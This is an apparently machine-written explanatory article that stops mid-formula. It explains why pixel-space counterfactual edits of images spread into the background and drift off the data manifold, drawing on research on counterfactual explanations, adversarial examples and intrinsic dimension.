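# Why pixel-space counterfactual edits of images fail: spread into the background and drift off the data manifold

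## What a counterfactual edit of an image is

A counterfactual edit is a changed version of an image that a classifier puts in a different class from the original. People make such edits to find out what the original decision depended on. For example, if changing a bird's beak changes the predicted species, the beak probably mattered. The idea comes from work on automated decisions about people. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that a lender could explain a refused loan by naming a change that would have reversed the decision, such as an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000, without disclosing how its model works. For an image, the counterfactual is another image, and the viewer has to work out the explanation by comparing the two.

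Often nobody can tell which change in an edited image flipped the classifier's answer. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, start from a photograph of a jay that a classifier labels correctly. A recent editing method then produces a version that the same classifier labels "bulbul", a different songbird. The new picture looks real and stays close to the original, but the bird's head, its feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption have changed. Any one of these changes, or a combination, could have flipped the answer. Sobieski and colleagues also warn of confirmation bias, since a viewer who already believes that the classifier relies on the head will see that the head has changed and look no further.

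### The classifier and its gradient

A digital image is a list of numbers, written x. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 in all, each between 0 and 1. A classifier is a function f that takes x and returns a probability for every class, with the probabilities adding up to one. The probability for class k, written p(k|x), is the class score of k, and the classifier's decision is the class with the highest score.

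The input gradient gives the rate at which a class score rises or falls when each of those 150,528 numbers alone changes slightly. Backpropagation computes all of these rates in one backward pass. Training uses backpropagation to adjust the network's parameters, whereas a search for a counterfactual edit keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts each pixel in the direction that raises the target class's score. The program then recomputes the gradient at the new image and takes another step.

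### The search objective in two forms

Without a leash, such a search could wander arbitrarily far from the original, so the usual objective has two terms. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, write it as

x̂ = argmin over x of [ L(k, f(x)) + λ d(x₀, x) ]

Here x₀ is the original image, k is the target class, x is any candidate, and x̂ is the candidate that minimizes the sum in brackets. The loss L is large when the classifier gives k a low score. The standard choice is −log p(k|x), which is about 4.6 when the score is 1% and about 0.1 when it is 90%. The distance d(x₀, x) measures how much the candidate differs from the original, and the weight λ sets how much each unit of distance adds to the sum.

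To illustrate the effect of λ with made-up numbers, suppose the jay photograph starts with a bulbul score of 1%. One candidate edit raises the score to 90% at a distance of 10, and another raises it to 60% at a distance of 4. The larger edit has the smaller sum at λ = 0.01 (0.21 against 0.55), but the smaller edit does at λ = 0.1 (0.91 against 1.11). At λ = 2, the untouched photograph has a smaller sum than either edit, just its loss of 4.6, so the search returns no counterfactual.

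Wachter and colleagues put the weight on the prediction term instead. Their objective is λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where x′ is the candidate, x the original and y′ the output they want, and they raise λ until the output is close enough to y′. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, also weight the prediction term. A large λ therefore favours a changed decision in these two papers but closeness to the original in Boreiko and colleagues' formula, which is easy to miss when comparing settings.

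Since λ has no direct interpretation, Boreiko and colleagues work with a budget instead:

maximise log p(k|x), subject to d(x₀, x) ≤ ε and every pixel value of x between 0 and 1

The number ε is the largest distance from the original that the search may use, and the condition on pixel values keeps the result a valid image. In the made-up case, an ε of 5 admits only the 60% edit and an ε of 10 admits both, so the search takes the 90% one. The search continues past the point where the decision flips, to the most confident image within that distance. This is useful for seeing which features the classifier associates with a class, though it can change more than the flip required. The search can also fail. In a user study by Boreiko and colleagues, the worst-rated edits were attempts to turn a paddle into a bearskin, and ε was too small for any of them to produce meaningful features of the new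 class. Other images need only a subtle change, so the researchers would ideally let the viewer vary ε and watch the edit grow.

Both forms have one term for the classifier's output and one for the size of the change, but no separate term for where in the image the change falls or whether the result looks like a photograph.

### Four demands

To explain a decision, an edit must change that decision, be small, be local, and produce a realistic image. Papers usually call changing the decision "validity" and smallness "proximity", and they often call realism "plausibility". Locality has no standard name, but much of it is covered by "sparsity".

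If the decision does not change, the edit shows only something that the classifier tolerates.

A counterfactual edit should be small so that it leaves out changes the decision did not need. Any photograph of a bulbul would get the answer "bulbul", but it would differ from the jay photograph in almost everything, and the viewer would not learn which difference counted. Researchers disagree about how strictly to require smallness. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, consider a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious". A faint mix of changes to unrelated pixels may be the smallest edit that flips the answer, but a decisive change to the mouth alone is far easier to understand. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, dropped distance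 scores from their evaluation because an edit that scatters many small changes over the image scores well, yet the user learns nothing from it. That is a good argument against ranking edits by distance, but an edit that also repaints everything irrelevant is no better, so the original reason for wanting small edits still holds.

A local edit changes only the part of the image that matters. Locality is separate from size. A faint tint over the whole photograph is a small change but not a local one, and repainting a beak is a local change even if every pixel in it changes a great deal. An explanation needs locality so that the viewer can tell which part of the image caused the new answer. In the jay example, Sobieski and colleagues allow changes only inside a marked region, and they get one bulbul edit that alters the head and another that alters the body. Oueslati and colleagues call localisation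 the "final hurdle" in making counterfactual images. But the part that matters need not be the object. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues insist that if a classifier relies on the background, a faithful edit has to change the background.

Realism matters partly because the viewer has to be able to name the change, such as a longer beak, for the edit to work as an explanation. A pattern of coloured specks doesn't meet that requirement. Realism also matters because the classifier learned from photographs, so its output on an image quite unlike a photograph is weak evidence about how it handles photographs. Wachter and colleagues argue that it is at least as important for the solution to come from a possible world as to be close to the starting point. The image doesn't have to be beautiful, though. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues consider a crude picture that exposes the feature a classifier uses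 more useful than a polished one that hides it.

### Adversarial examples and the data manifold

Adversarial examples are the best-known case of satisfying the formula without explaining anything. An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that people see no difference, but the classifier changes its answer. In the standard illustration, which *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reproduces, a small perturbation makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Each pixel value changes by less than 1/255 of its range, so an ordinary 8-bit image file could not store the change. According to the same paper, the strict definition requires a mistake but not an invisible change, though papers on counterfactual images mostly use the term for the invisible kind.

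Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made such images in a single step. They computed the input gradient, kept only its sign at each pixel, and moved every pixel by the same tiny amount in the direction that made the correct label less likely. Aimed at a target class k instead, the step is

x = x₀ + η · sign(∇ log p(k|x₀))

where ∇ log p(k|x₀) is the gradient of the log score with respect to the pixels and η is the size of the step. This is also the most obvious first move in a search for a counterfactual edit. Oueslati and colleagues warn that the search can collapse into exactly this kind of attack, because the result changes the decision and stays close to the original, and the objective asks for nothing else.

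Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name". *Semantics and explanation* (2020) raises a puzzle about this equivalence: if the two procedures are formally the same, why does one seem to explain a decision and the other only to expose a malfunction? Freiesleben's *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes the two by requiring that an adversarial example be misclassified and that a counterfactual be as close as possible to the original. Whether an edited image is misclassified depends on its true label, which is not part of the objective, so a program that minimises the objective can return either kind of image.

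A person can see the difference between a true and a false counterfactual by looking at the results. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) shows one of each for turning "not smiling" into "smiling", alongside its pixel-by-pixel difference from the original. Adversarial changes are often barely visible and can resemble random noise, whereas a useful counterfactual must not be too subtle and should ideally alter a single concept.

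One explanation for the failure is geometric. An image made of 150,528 randomly chosen pixel values looks like coloured static. Realistic images make up an extremely thin part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, and researchers call that part the data manifold. The manifold is curved, so a straight line between two realistic images can leave it. For example, every frame in a film of a jay turning its head is a realistic image, so the film traces a path along the manifold. But averaging the first and last frames pixel by pixel produces a double exposure with two ghostly heads, which lies off the manifold. Wachter and colleagues tentatively suggest that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images.

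Bender, Herrmann and colleagues therefore add to the search the condition that the edited image must lie on the manifold. Nobody has a formula for the manifold, so in practice a generative model, a network that has learned to produce images like those in a dataset, stands in for it. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains an image generator against a second network that tries to tell its output from real photographs. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and produces a new image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. The survey *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, by Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, describes how all three have been used to make counterfactual edits. VAEs tend to produce blurry images and GANs are often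 unstable to train, and diffusion models have become the standard choice.

### Drift and spread

Pixel-space edits fail by drifting off the data manifold and by spreading over the picture. Faint noise across the whole image does both, but either failure can occur without the other. The jay-to-bulbul edit passes for a realistic photograph, so it has not obviously drifted, but its changes reach from the bird's head to the caption.

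Sobieski and colleagues also give an example of the reverse. They tried to turn a zebra into a sorrel, a reddish-brown horse, while allowing changes only in a region covering the animal. Their simplest version plugs the classifier's gradient directly into a generative model that fills in missing parts of images. This left the surroundings unchanged, but the model filled the region with unrealistic content that the gradient had little influence on. A picture of a dung beetle in Boreiko and colleagues fails in a similar way on a smaller scale. Under one choice of distance, the edit changes very few pixels and gives some of them extreme, unnatural colours.

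Fixing one failure can thus leave the other in place. A generative model can keep the whole image realistic and still change the branch. If a mask protects the branch, the edit can still make the animal sitting on it look unlike anything in a real photograph.

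## Why constraints that work on tables fail on images

Wachter and colleagues tested their objective on tables of personal records, where it produced explanations that anyone can read. The same objective usually produces noise when applied to the pixels of a photograph. Much of the difference comes from what a table's columns supply that pixels don't.

### The law-school example

In one of these tables, a small neural network predicts a law student's first-year average grade from three columns: earlier grade-point average (GPA), entrance exam score (LSAT) and race, with 0 for white and 1 for black. A predicted score of 0 means an average student. One white student had a GPA of 3.7, an LSAT of 48.0 and a predicted score of 0.54. Wachter and colleagues asked what would have to differ for the prediction to come out at 0. The answer depended heavily on the distance in the objective:

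| Distance used in the search | GPA | LSAT |
|---|---|---|
| (Original record) | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| Squared differences | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared differences, scaled by each column's spread | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by each column's spread | 3.7 | 32.4 |

With plain squared differences, a point of GPA costs as much as a point of LSAT, although GPAs span a far narrower range. The search therefore changed mostly the GPA and ended at −1.6, which no student can have. The distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend is

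d(x₀, x) = Σₖ |x₀,ₖ − xₖ| / MADₖ

where k runs over the columns. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of column k, the median of how far the records lie from that column's median. A column that varies a lot between students is therefore cheap to change. Here the GPA stays the same, so the whole distance is 15.6 / MAD for the LSAT column.

Absolute differences also keep the number of changed columns low. With squared differences, halving a change cuts its penalty to a quarter, so spreading the change over several columns lowers the total. With absolute differences, halving a change only halves its penalty, so the search can make the whole change in the column that moves the score most per unit of penalty. The result fits in one sentence: "If your LSAT was 32.4, you would have an average predicted score."

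Race needed separate treatment because the unconstrained search gave it values such as 0.9 and −1.0. Capping the column between 0 and 1 would still allow 0.9, so Wachter and colleagues ran the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer result. For a black student with an LSAT score of 28.0, this result raised the score to 33.5 and changed the student's race to white. Nobody can act on that, but it shows that the prediction depends on race.

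They also tried the edits on an eight-column table of medical data used to predict diabetes risk. They kept every column within the range found in the training data, and the edits typically changed only a few columns. For one woman, a plasma glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5 would have given a risk score of 0.51.

### What the columns supply

Every column in these tables has a name and a unit, so a reader can be told about a change in a sentence. Each column also has a range of valid values, so a reader can tell at once that a GPA of −1.6 is wrong. Other researchers have developed further techniques that rely on these properties, and *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) describes many of them in a review of 39 papers.

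Since columns are countable, a method can limit how many of them change, and one of the reviewed papers sets the limit at two. Other methods reduce the number of changed columns after the search. They sort the changed columns from the smallest relative change to the largest and restore the original values one at a time, for as long as the new decision holds.

A method can also lock a column, such as race or country of origin. Some methods distinguish between columns a person can change directly and columns like credit score, which changes only when something else does, such as income.

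Plausibility checks use either rules or other records. A rule might say that an edit that adds a degree must also raise the applicant's age. Without rules, a method can require the edited record to lie close to its nearest neighbours in the training data. A method called FACE uses only existing records, and looks for the shortest path through them to one that received the desired decision.

### The same devices on pixels

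Treated as a row in a table, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 columns, none of which has a fixed meaning. The same position may show a beak in one photograph and sky in the next, so an instruction such as "the red value in row 90, column 113 should be 0.2 higher" is clear but explains nothing.

Limiting the number of changed features doesn't help either. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift) points to attacks that often make a network misclassify an image by altering a single pixel. Such an edit is ideally sparse by the tabular standard, and a viewer can find the changed pixel, but the edit explains no more than invisible noise does.

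A lock fixes the value at a given position. In a table, a bank can hold age fixed by locking one column. In a portrait, age shows in the skin, the hair and the outline of the face, and the same pixels carry everything else about the person. Restricting pixels to their legal ranges doesn't ensure a realistic image either, because coloured static also stays within those ranges. Realism depends on which pixel values occur together, and nobody can write that down as a rule, as they can for the relationship between degrees and ages.

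That leaves the comparison with nearby records, which depends on how distance is measured. Pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity. Suppose a picture of vertical black and white stripes, each eight pixels wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel. One pixel column in every eight flips, so 18,816 of the 150,528 numbers change by 1. The Euclidean distance between the two pictures is √18,816, or about 137, though most people would call them the same picture. Changing every number in the original by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, gives a distance of only about 1.5. The shifted picture is therefore 90 times as far from the original as the one with the small changes. If distance is instead the sum of absolute differences, the two values are 18,816 and 590, a factor of 32.

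Dividing each pixel difference by the spread of values at that position doesn't fix the distance measure. In a varied collection of photographs, the spread is roughly the same at every position, so all the terms change by about the same factor. A nearest-neighbour check using this distance would accept faint noise and could reject an image in which a bird had only turned its head.

A better distance measure would solve only half of the problem. It would place the shifted picture closer to the original, but it would also, correctly, keep the noisy picture close, since people can't tell it from the original. Freiesleben argues that a well-chosen distance would therefore not be enough, and attributes part of the problem to the classifier, which has not learned the robust concepts people use to tell objects apart.

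### One method, two kinds of result

Wachter and colleagues offered two reasons why the same algorithm gives explanations on tables but adversarial examples on images. They argued that the standard attacks use unsuitable distance measures and that the resulting images don't come from a possible world. Browne and Swift reject both reasons. The one-pixel attack changes as few variables as possible and is still adversarial. Adversarial images have also fooled classifiers after someone printed them and photographed the printout with a poor camera, so it is odd to call them impossible.

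Browne and Swift attribute the difference to the meaning of what changes. Income, GPA and race all mean something to the person who receives the explanation, and an edit that changes race is informative even though the decision shouldn't depend on race. Individual pixels mean almost nothing, and the things people care about in a picture are spread across many of them. Browne and Swift therefore suggest building counterfactuals from a network's internal features. In an invented example, a network labels a photograph "building", but would have labeled it "car" if a neuron that responds to hubcaps had been more active. They concede that this requires neurons with clear meanings, and that researchers have found single neurons that respond to cats, foxes and cars.

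Freiesleben instead uses the true label to distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples. If a classifier were always right, a search could still turn a handwritten 3 into a similar-looking 9, which would be a good counterfactual. But no adversarial example could exist, because the classifier would make no mistakes, so the two can't be the same thing. Freiesleben's other criterion, closeness, matters less. An attack only needs to be close enough to the original, but a counterfactual that isn't the closest one available can mislead. For example, if a counterfactual switches a loan applicant from female to male when its other changes would have been enough for approval, gender wrongly looks like a cause of the refusal.

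A mathematical comparison came from Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*. Suppose the classifier's score is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, and the decision changes where f(x) = 0. DeepFool, a well-known attack, goes straight to the nearest point on that boundary:

step = −f(x) / ‖w‖² · w

Wachter and colleagues' search, with a squared Euclidean distance weighted by λ and a target score of 0, takes the step

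step = −f(x) / (λ + ‖w‖²) · w

The attack and the counterfactual search move the record in the same direction but by slightly different distances. For w = (3, 4) and f(x) = −10, the attack moves it by (1.2, 1.6), and the search with λ = 1 moves it by (1.15, 1.54). The difference shrinks to zero as λ approaches zero. It is also smaller for records that start near the boundary, as are the upper bounds Pawelczyk and colleagues derive for it. With suitable settings, an attack by Carlini and Wagner reaches the same point as the counterfactual search.

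They find a similar match between two methods that search with a generative model, C-CHVAE for explanation and NAE for attack. If both use the same generator and neither holds any columns fixed, their objectives are identical. Their results then differ by at most L(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the distances the two searches move in the generator's input space and L is the largest factor by which the generator can stretch a distance.

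Experiments on real tables gave similar results. Pawelczyk and colleagues ranked the columns by how each method changed them, for neural networks trained on income data and on criminal records. The rankings correlated at 0.92 to 1.00 when an explanation method and an attack both followed the gradient or both used a generative model, and at 0.63 to 0.74 when one followed the gradient and the other used a generative model. However, the experiments let every column change and used Euclidean distance throughout, so they left out the locked columns and absolute differences that made the law-school results so easy to read.

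### Whether the answers conflict

These papers mostly address different questions. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare what the algorithms return, Freiesleben asks whether the classifier is right about the returned input, and Browne and Swift ask whether a person can understand the change. Even when two methods return the same record, the classifier could be wrong about it, or a person could be unable to understand the change.

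In *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) tested how often an edit changes the true label as well as the prediction. They ran three explanation methods and three attacks on four tables, including the law-school data. An invented record has no known true label, so they simulated one by majority vote among the five most similar records in a held-out set, using only some of the columns. If an edit failed to change this label, they pushed it up to five steps further in the same direction.

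The explanation method DiCE and the attack PGD usually performed best. The other gradient attacks often did better than Wachter and colleagues' method, though the attacks generally made larger changes. So on a table, an attack can produce sound advice, and an explanation method can produce an adversarial example. The choice of distance made little difference, but the classifier's accuracy mattered more. When Leemann and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels, the resulting classifiers gave more adversarial edits. Training against small perturbations reduced adversarial edits, most clearly on the law-school data. These results depend on a simulated ground truth, but they support Freiesleben's view that whether an edit is adversarial depends on the label, not the algorithm.

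Researchers disagree over what counts as an explanation. Freiesleben describes a loan applicant who gets approved by claiming to own two more pets. The edit has a clear meaning but is still adversarial, because pets don't make anyone creditworthy, so meaning alone can't define an adversarial example. Yet "two more pets and you would have got the loan" is an excellent explanation of a bad model. We can therefore use the true label to judge whether the classifier made a mistake, but not whether the edit explains its behaviour, and Freiesleben accepts that a counterfactual may be misclassified. Browne and Swift's answer is more useful for the failure on images. They argue that the noise explains nothing because nobody can say what changed.

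Freiesleben also objects that some methods give meaningful counterfactuals for images without using the network's internal concepts. One of them uses a differently classified image to find the regions that shift the decision. This refutes the claim that internal concepts are indispensable, but it fits the broader point about meaning well enough, since a person can name a region of a bird.

*Generative Example-Based Explanations* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) defines counterfactuals and adversarial examples identically, except that a counterfactual must be likely under the distribution of real data and an adversarial example must be unlikely. This can conflict with Freiesleben's definition. Suppose an edit puts snow behind a husky and the classifier now labels the image "wolf". The picture is realistic, so it can be a counterfactual for Vaeth and colleagues, but the label is wrong,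 so for Freiesleben it is adversarial if the edit is small enough. The edit is valuable under either definition to someone who wants to know what the classifier relies on.

### From digits to photographs

Wachter and colleagues did not extend their method to images when they proposed it, arguing that researchers first needed a better way to characterise such data. The field largely developed on tables. When Verma and colleagues listed the commonly used datasets in 2020, 13 were tables and one, MNIST, was a collection of images. Each MNIST image is a greyscale handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers.

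Researchers have since moved on to full-size photographs, such as the jay that Sobieski and colleagues edited, mostly with the help of generative models. Vaeth and colleagues call the results visually stunning but complain that the methods lack systematic, comparable evaluation. In their own version, the search considers only images drawn from a generative model and looks among them for the largest value of

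λ p(k|x) − d(x₀, x)

For images, the generative model replaces the rules and nearby records that keep edits to a table realistic. One can check a single edit by comparing the number of bits the model needs to encode it with the number needed for the original photograph. A realistic edit should need about as many bits as the original, and an adversarial example many more.

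## Why the cheapest pixel change leaves the data manifold

The smallest edit that flips an ordinary classifier's decision usually consists of thousands of tiny pixel changes that never occur together in a real photograph. Each one barely moves the class score, but together they move it more than the few changes a person could recognise.

### Tangent and off-manifold directions

In the film of a jay turning its head, neighbouring frames differ by a small pixel change that turns one realistic image into another. Such a change points in a tangent direction. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) defines the tangent space at an image as the set of all directions in which a small step ends close to the manifold. For the jay photograph, these might include slightly warmer light or a slightly longer beak. Off-manifold directions are perpendicular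 to all tangent directions, and adding faint static moves the image almost entirely in off-manifold directions.

Any small edit v is the sum of a tangent part and an off-manifold part:

v = Pv + (v − Pv)

where P is the projection onto the tangent space. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, define on-manifold and off-manifold noise with the same projection. Bordt and colleagues measure how closely a direction follows the manifold by the ratio ‖Pv‖ / ‖v‖, which is 1 for a tangent direction and 0 for one that leads straight off. A random direction scores about √(k/d), where k is the number of tangent directions and d the number of pixel values. With 30 tangent directions and 150,528 pixel values, that comes to 0.014.

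All this holds only for short steps, because the manifold is curved.

### How many tangent directions there are

The intrinsic dimension of the data is the number of tangent directions. One common way to estimate it is to compare the distances from each image to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is typically 41% farther than the first in two dimensions, but about 2% farther in 30 dimensions.

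Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, used three methods to estimate the intrinsic dimension of MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, and ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches. One method, local PCA, counts the directions in which an image's neighbours vary appreciably. The other two use distances between neighbours.

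| Images | Values per image | Local PCA | Maximum likelihood | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 38 | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 28 | 32 |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | 12,288 | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| ImageNet, 320 by 320 pixels | 307,200 | 12 | 23 | 31 |

The estimators' results differ by a factor of about three, but all are far below the number of pixel values. Resolution has little effect on them. The larger ImageNet pictures have 25 times as many values as the smaller ones, but their estimated dimension is only about two higher.

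Newer estimates are higher. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) reports 21 to 45 dimensions for ImageNet koalas and 22 to 59 for butterflies, depending on the estimator. Evening out the contrast between photographs raised two of the koala estimates to about 70. Methods based on diffusion models give even higher estimates. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and states that maximum likelihood severely underestimates the true number.

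The manifold's exact dimension makes little difference here, because most directions lead off it under any of these estimates. Even if the MNIST manifold has 152 dimensions, more than 80% of the 784 directions in pixel space lead off it. For a photograph with 150,528 values, more than 99% of directions would lead away from realistic images even if the true dimension were ten times the highest koala estimate.

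### A linear example

The large number of off-manifold directions matters only if the classifier's score depends on them. Suppose it does, weakly. In an invented example, the score is linear, with a weight of 1 on each of ten tangent directions and 0.1 on each of 3,000 off-manifold directions, and all the directions are perpendicular to each other. The search must find the shortest edit that raises the score by 4.

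For a linear score, the shortest edit runs along the weight vector w, and its length is 4 / ‖w‖. The squared length of w is

10 × 1² + 3,000 × 0.1² = 10 + 30 = 40

so the edit has a length of 4 / √40, or 0.63. It changes each tangent direction by 0.1 and each off-manifold direction by only 0.01. But the 3,000 small changes contribute 3 of the 4 points, and they make up three quarters of the edit's squared length. An edit that uses only the ten tangent directions needs a length of 4 / √10, or 1.26. Staying on the manifold therefore costs twice the distance, and an objective that penalises distance will reject it.

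The result depends on the weights as well as on the number of directions. If the off-manifold weights were 0.01 instead of 0.1, they would account for only 3% of the squared length, and the free edit would be barely shorter than the tangent one.

The gap widens if the search limits the largest single change instead of the total length. A change of 4 / (10 + 300), or 0.013, in each of the 3,010 directions is then enough, whereas using only the ten tangent directions requires a change of 0.4 in each, 31 times as much.

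Bordt and colleagues measured the tangent fraction in trained networks. They generated images of digits, 32 by 32 pixels in size, from ten underlying numbers so that they would know the manifold exactly, and then trained a classifier on the images. The classifier's input gradient had an average tangent fraction of 0.31, compared with 0.10 for a random direction and 0.5 for the invented classifier above. A gradient with a fraction of 0.31 still has about 90% of its squared length off the manifold. Enlarging the images to 256 by 256 pixels, which adds pixels but no new content, lowered the fraction further.

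### Why training leaves such weights in place

Training changes a weight only if the change improves the network's answers on the training images. If those images don't vary in some direction, a weight on that direction doesn't affect how well the network tells them apart, so training won't correct the weight even if it is harmful.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a version of this for a simple case. Their network has the form

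N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x)

and its sign gives the predicted label. The training images lie exactly in a flat subspace, which leaves ℓ of the d input directions perpendicular to the data. Only the first-layer weights wᵢ learn. Each training step adds multiples of training images to wᵢ, and since every training image lies in the subspace, so does every update. The part of wᵢ that points out of the subspace keeps the random value it had before training began.

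These leftovers add up. If k of the network's m neurons are active for an image, the off-manifold part of the input gradient has, with high probability, a length of at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

With half the neurons active and nearly all directions off the manifold, this is about 0.5, however long training lasts. Under further conditions, Melamed and colleagues show that a small off-manifold step flips the label, and that the same direction works for every image in the subspace. The length of this step is proportional to the network's output, which is usually far smaller than the length of the image.

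The proof implies two ways to reduce the leftover weights. Training can start with smaller weights, or it can use weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step and so gradually removes the leftovers. In an experiment on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights in the first layer made off-manifold attacks harder but had almost no effect on attacks within the data subspace.

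Real photographs don't lie exactly in a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 216 for 95%. The remaining 5% is spread over more than 2,800 directions, and this small variation could carry information about the class.

### The dimension-gap theorem

Haldar and colleagues locate the vulnerable weights elsewhere. In their model, images fall into k clusters, and each cluster has one of two labels. An observed image is

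x̃ = Mx + ζ + ω

where x is a list of d numbers that holds the content, and the matrix M places it among D pixel values without changing any distances. The term ζ is a faint random pattern that all images in a cluster share, and ω is a little noise. The dimension gap is g = D − d.

The theorem assumes that the cluster centres are equally long and nearly perpendicular to each other, that images stay close to their centres, and that the shared patterns are neither too strong nor too weak. It also assumes that a two-layer network has trained until it converges, with both layers learning. Such a network classifies new images from the same clusters correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as D grows. Nevertheless, with high probability there is an off-manifold change that flips the answer, and its size is at most of the order of

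- d / (c √(k g τ²)), measured as Euclidean length
- d √(2 log 2g) / (c g τ), measured as the largest change to any one pixel

Here τ is the typical strength of ζ at a pixel, and c is the share of clusters that carry the less common label.

In the simulations, τ² shrinks in proportion to 1/D, so the Euclidean bound levels off as the gap grows, while the bound on the largest pixel change falls towards zero. The bound on the largest pixel change shrinks about eightfold when the gap grows from 1,000 to 100,000.

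The cause is the shared pattern ζ. After convergence, each neuron's weights are a weighted sum of training images, so they contain a weighted sum of the ζ patterns. On clean images, this sum of patterns contributes about the same amount for every image in a cluster, so it works like a constant. Haldar and colleagues call it a "volatile bias". An attacker can shift it by adding the patterns of one label's clusters to an image and subtracting those of the other label's clusters.

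This differs from Melamed and colleagues' explanation, in which the harmful weights are left over from before training. Haldar and colleagues object that these leftover weights stop mattering if training continues to convergence, because only the learned weights keep growing. Their own result doesn't depend on the starting weights, and in their simulations, smaller starting weights and weight decay made the network only slightly more robust. They concede that real training always stops early, so leftover weights may still play a part. A real network could have both kinds of weight.

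The theorem supports less about counterfactual edits than its informal summary suggests. It gives upper limits on the size of a change for two-layer networks. In Euclidean length, the limit is about as small for a change along the manifold as for a change off it. The two limits differ clearly only when size is measured by the largest pixel change. The evidence that an unrestricted search actually leaves the manifold comes from the simulations. With d fixed at 100, the share of an unrestricted attack that lay along the manifold fell as the number of pixel values rose. With 2,000 pixel values, networks became more robust as d increased.

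### Borders, resolution and a digit 5

Haldar and colleagues widened the gap on real images by putting grey borders around MNIST digits. A three-pixel border raises the number of values per image from 784 to 1,156 but leaves the distance between any two images unchanged, because every image gets the same border. Networks trained on the padded digits were easier to fool. The Euclidean length of the change needed to fool them fell as the border widened and then levelled off, as the theorem predicts. Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, showed the same pattern for attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

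They also trained classifiers to tell dogs from churches in images 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. All reached about 99% accuracy, but those trained on larger images were more vulnerable to attack. This is weaker evidence because the attacks limited only the change per pixel, which allows an edit five times as long at 320 pixels as at 64, since there are 25 times as many values to change.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports a similar trend with datasets built to isolate the effect of resolution. On one of them, VegSeed, the mean squared change per pixel that switched an image to a chosen class fell from 0.00255 at 64 pixels to 0.0000971 at 400, a factor of 26. Larger images therefore allowed fainter edits, but the number of pixels rose by a factor of 39, so the total squared change grew by about half. The paper leaves open whether the cause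 is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or the networks.

Haldar and colleagues also give an example of an off-manifold edit. They edit a handwritten 5 in two ways, and the network reads both results as a 3. One edit follows the manifold and visibly alters the digit. The off-manifold edit makes only minor changes to background pixels, and a person still sees a 5.

In MNIST, such an edit is likely to fall in the background. The background is plain black in every training image, so the network was never trained on a slightly grey one, and its response there depends on weights that training did not constrain. Spreading into the background and drifting off the manifold therefore happen together in MNIST, whereas either can occur alone in a photograph because its background is more varied.

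### High confidence without visible features

Full-size photographs show the same effect. Boreiko and colleagues ran their search on a standard ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The classifier assigned the edited images to the target class with high confidence, but the images contained no features of that class and no other meaningful change, even with a distance that favours concentrated edits. In the same search on classifiers trained to resist small perturbations, confidence rose only when recognisable features of the target class appeared.

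Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, asked how much of pixel space a classifier confidently assigns to a class. They started from images of pure random noise and followed the gradient until the target score passed a threshold, which was 80% for ImageNet. For a standard ResNet-50, the resulting images varied in more than 130,000 of the 150,528 possible directions. Real photographs of one class varied in about 20. The measure here is the participation ratio,

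(Σλ)² / Σλ²

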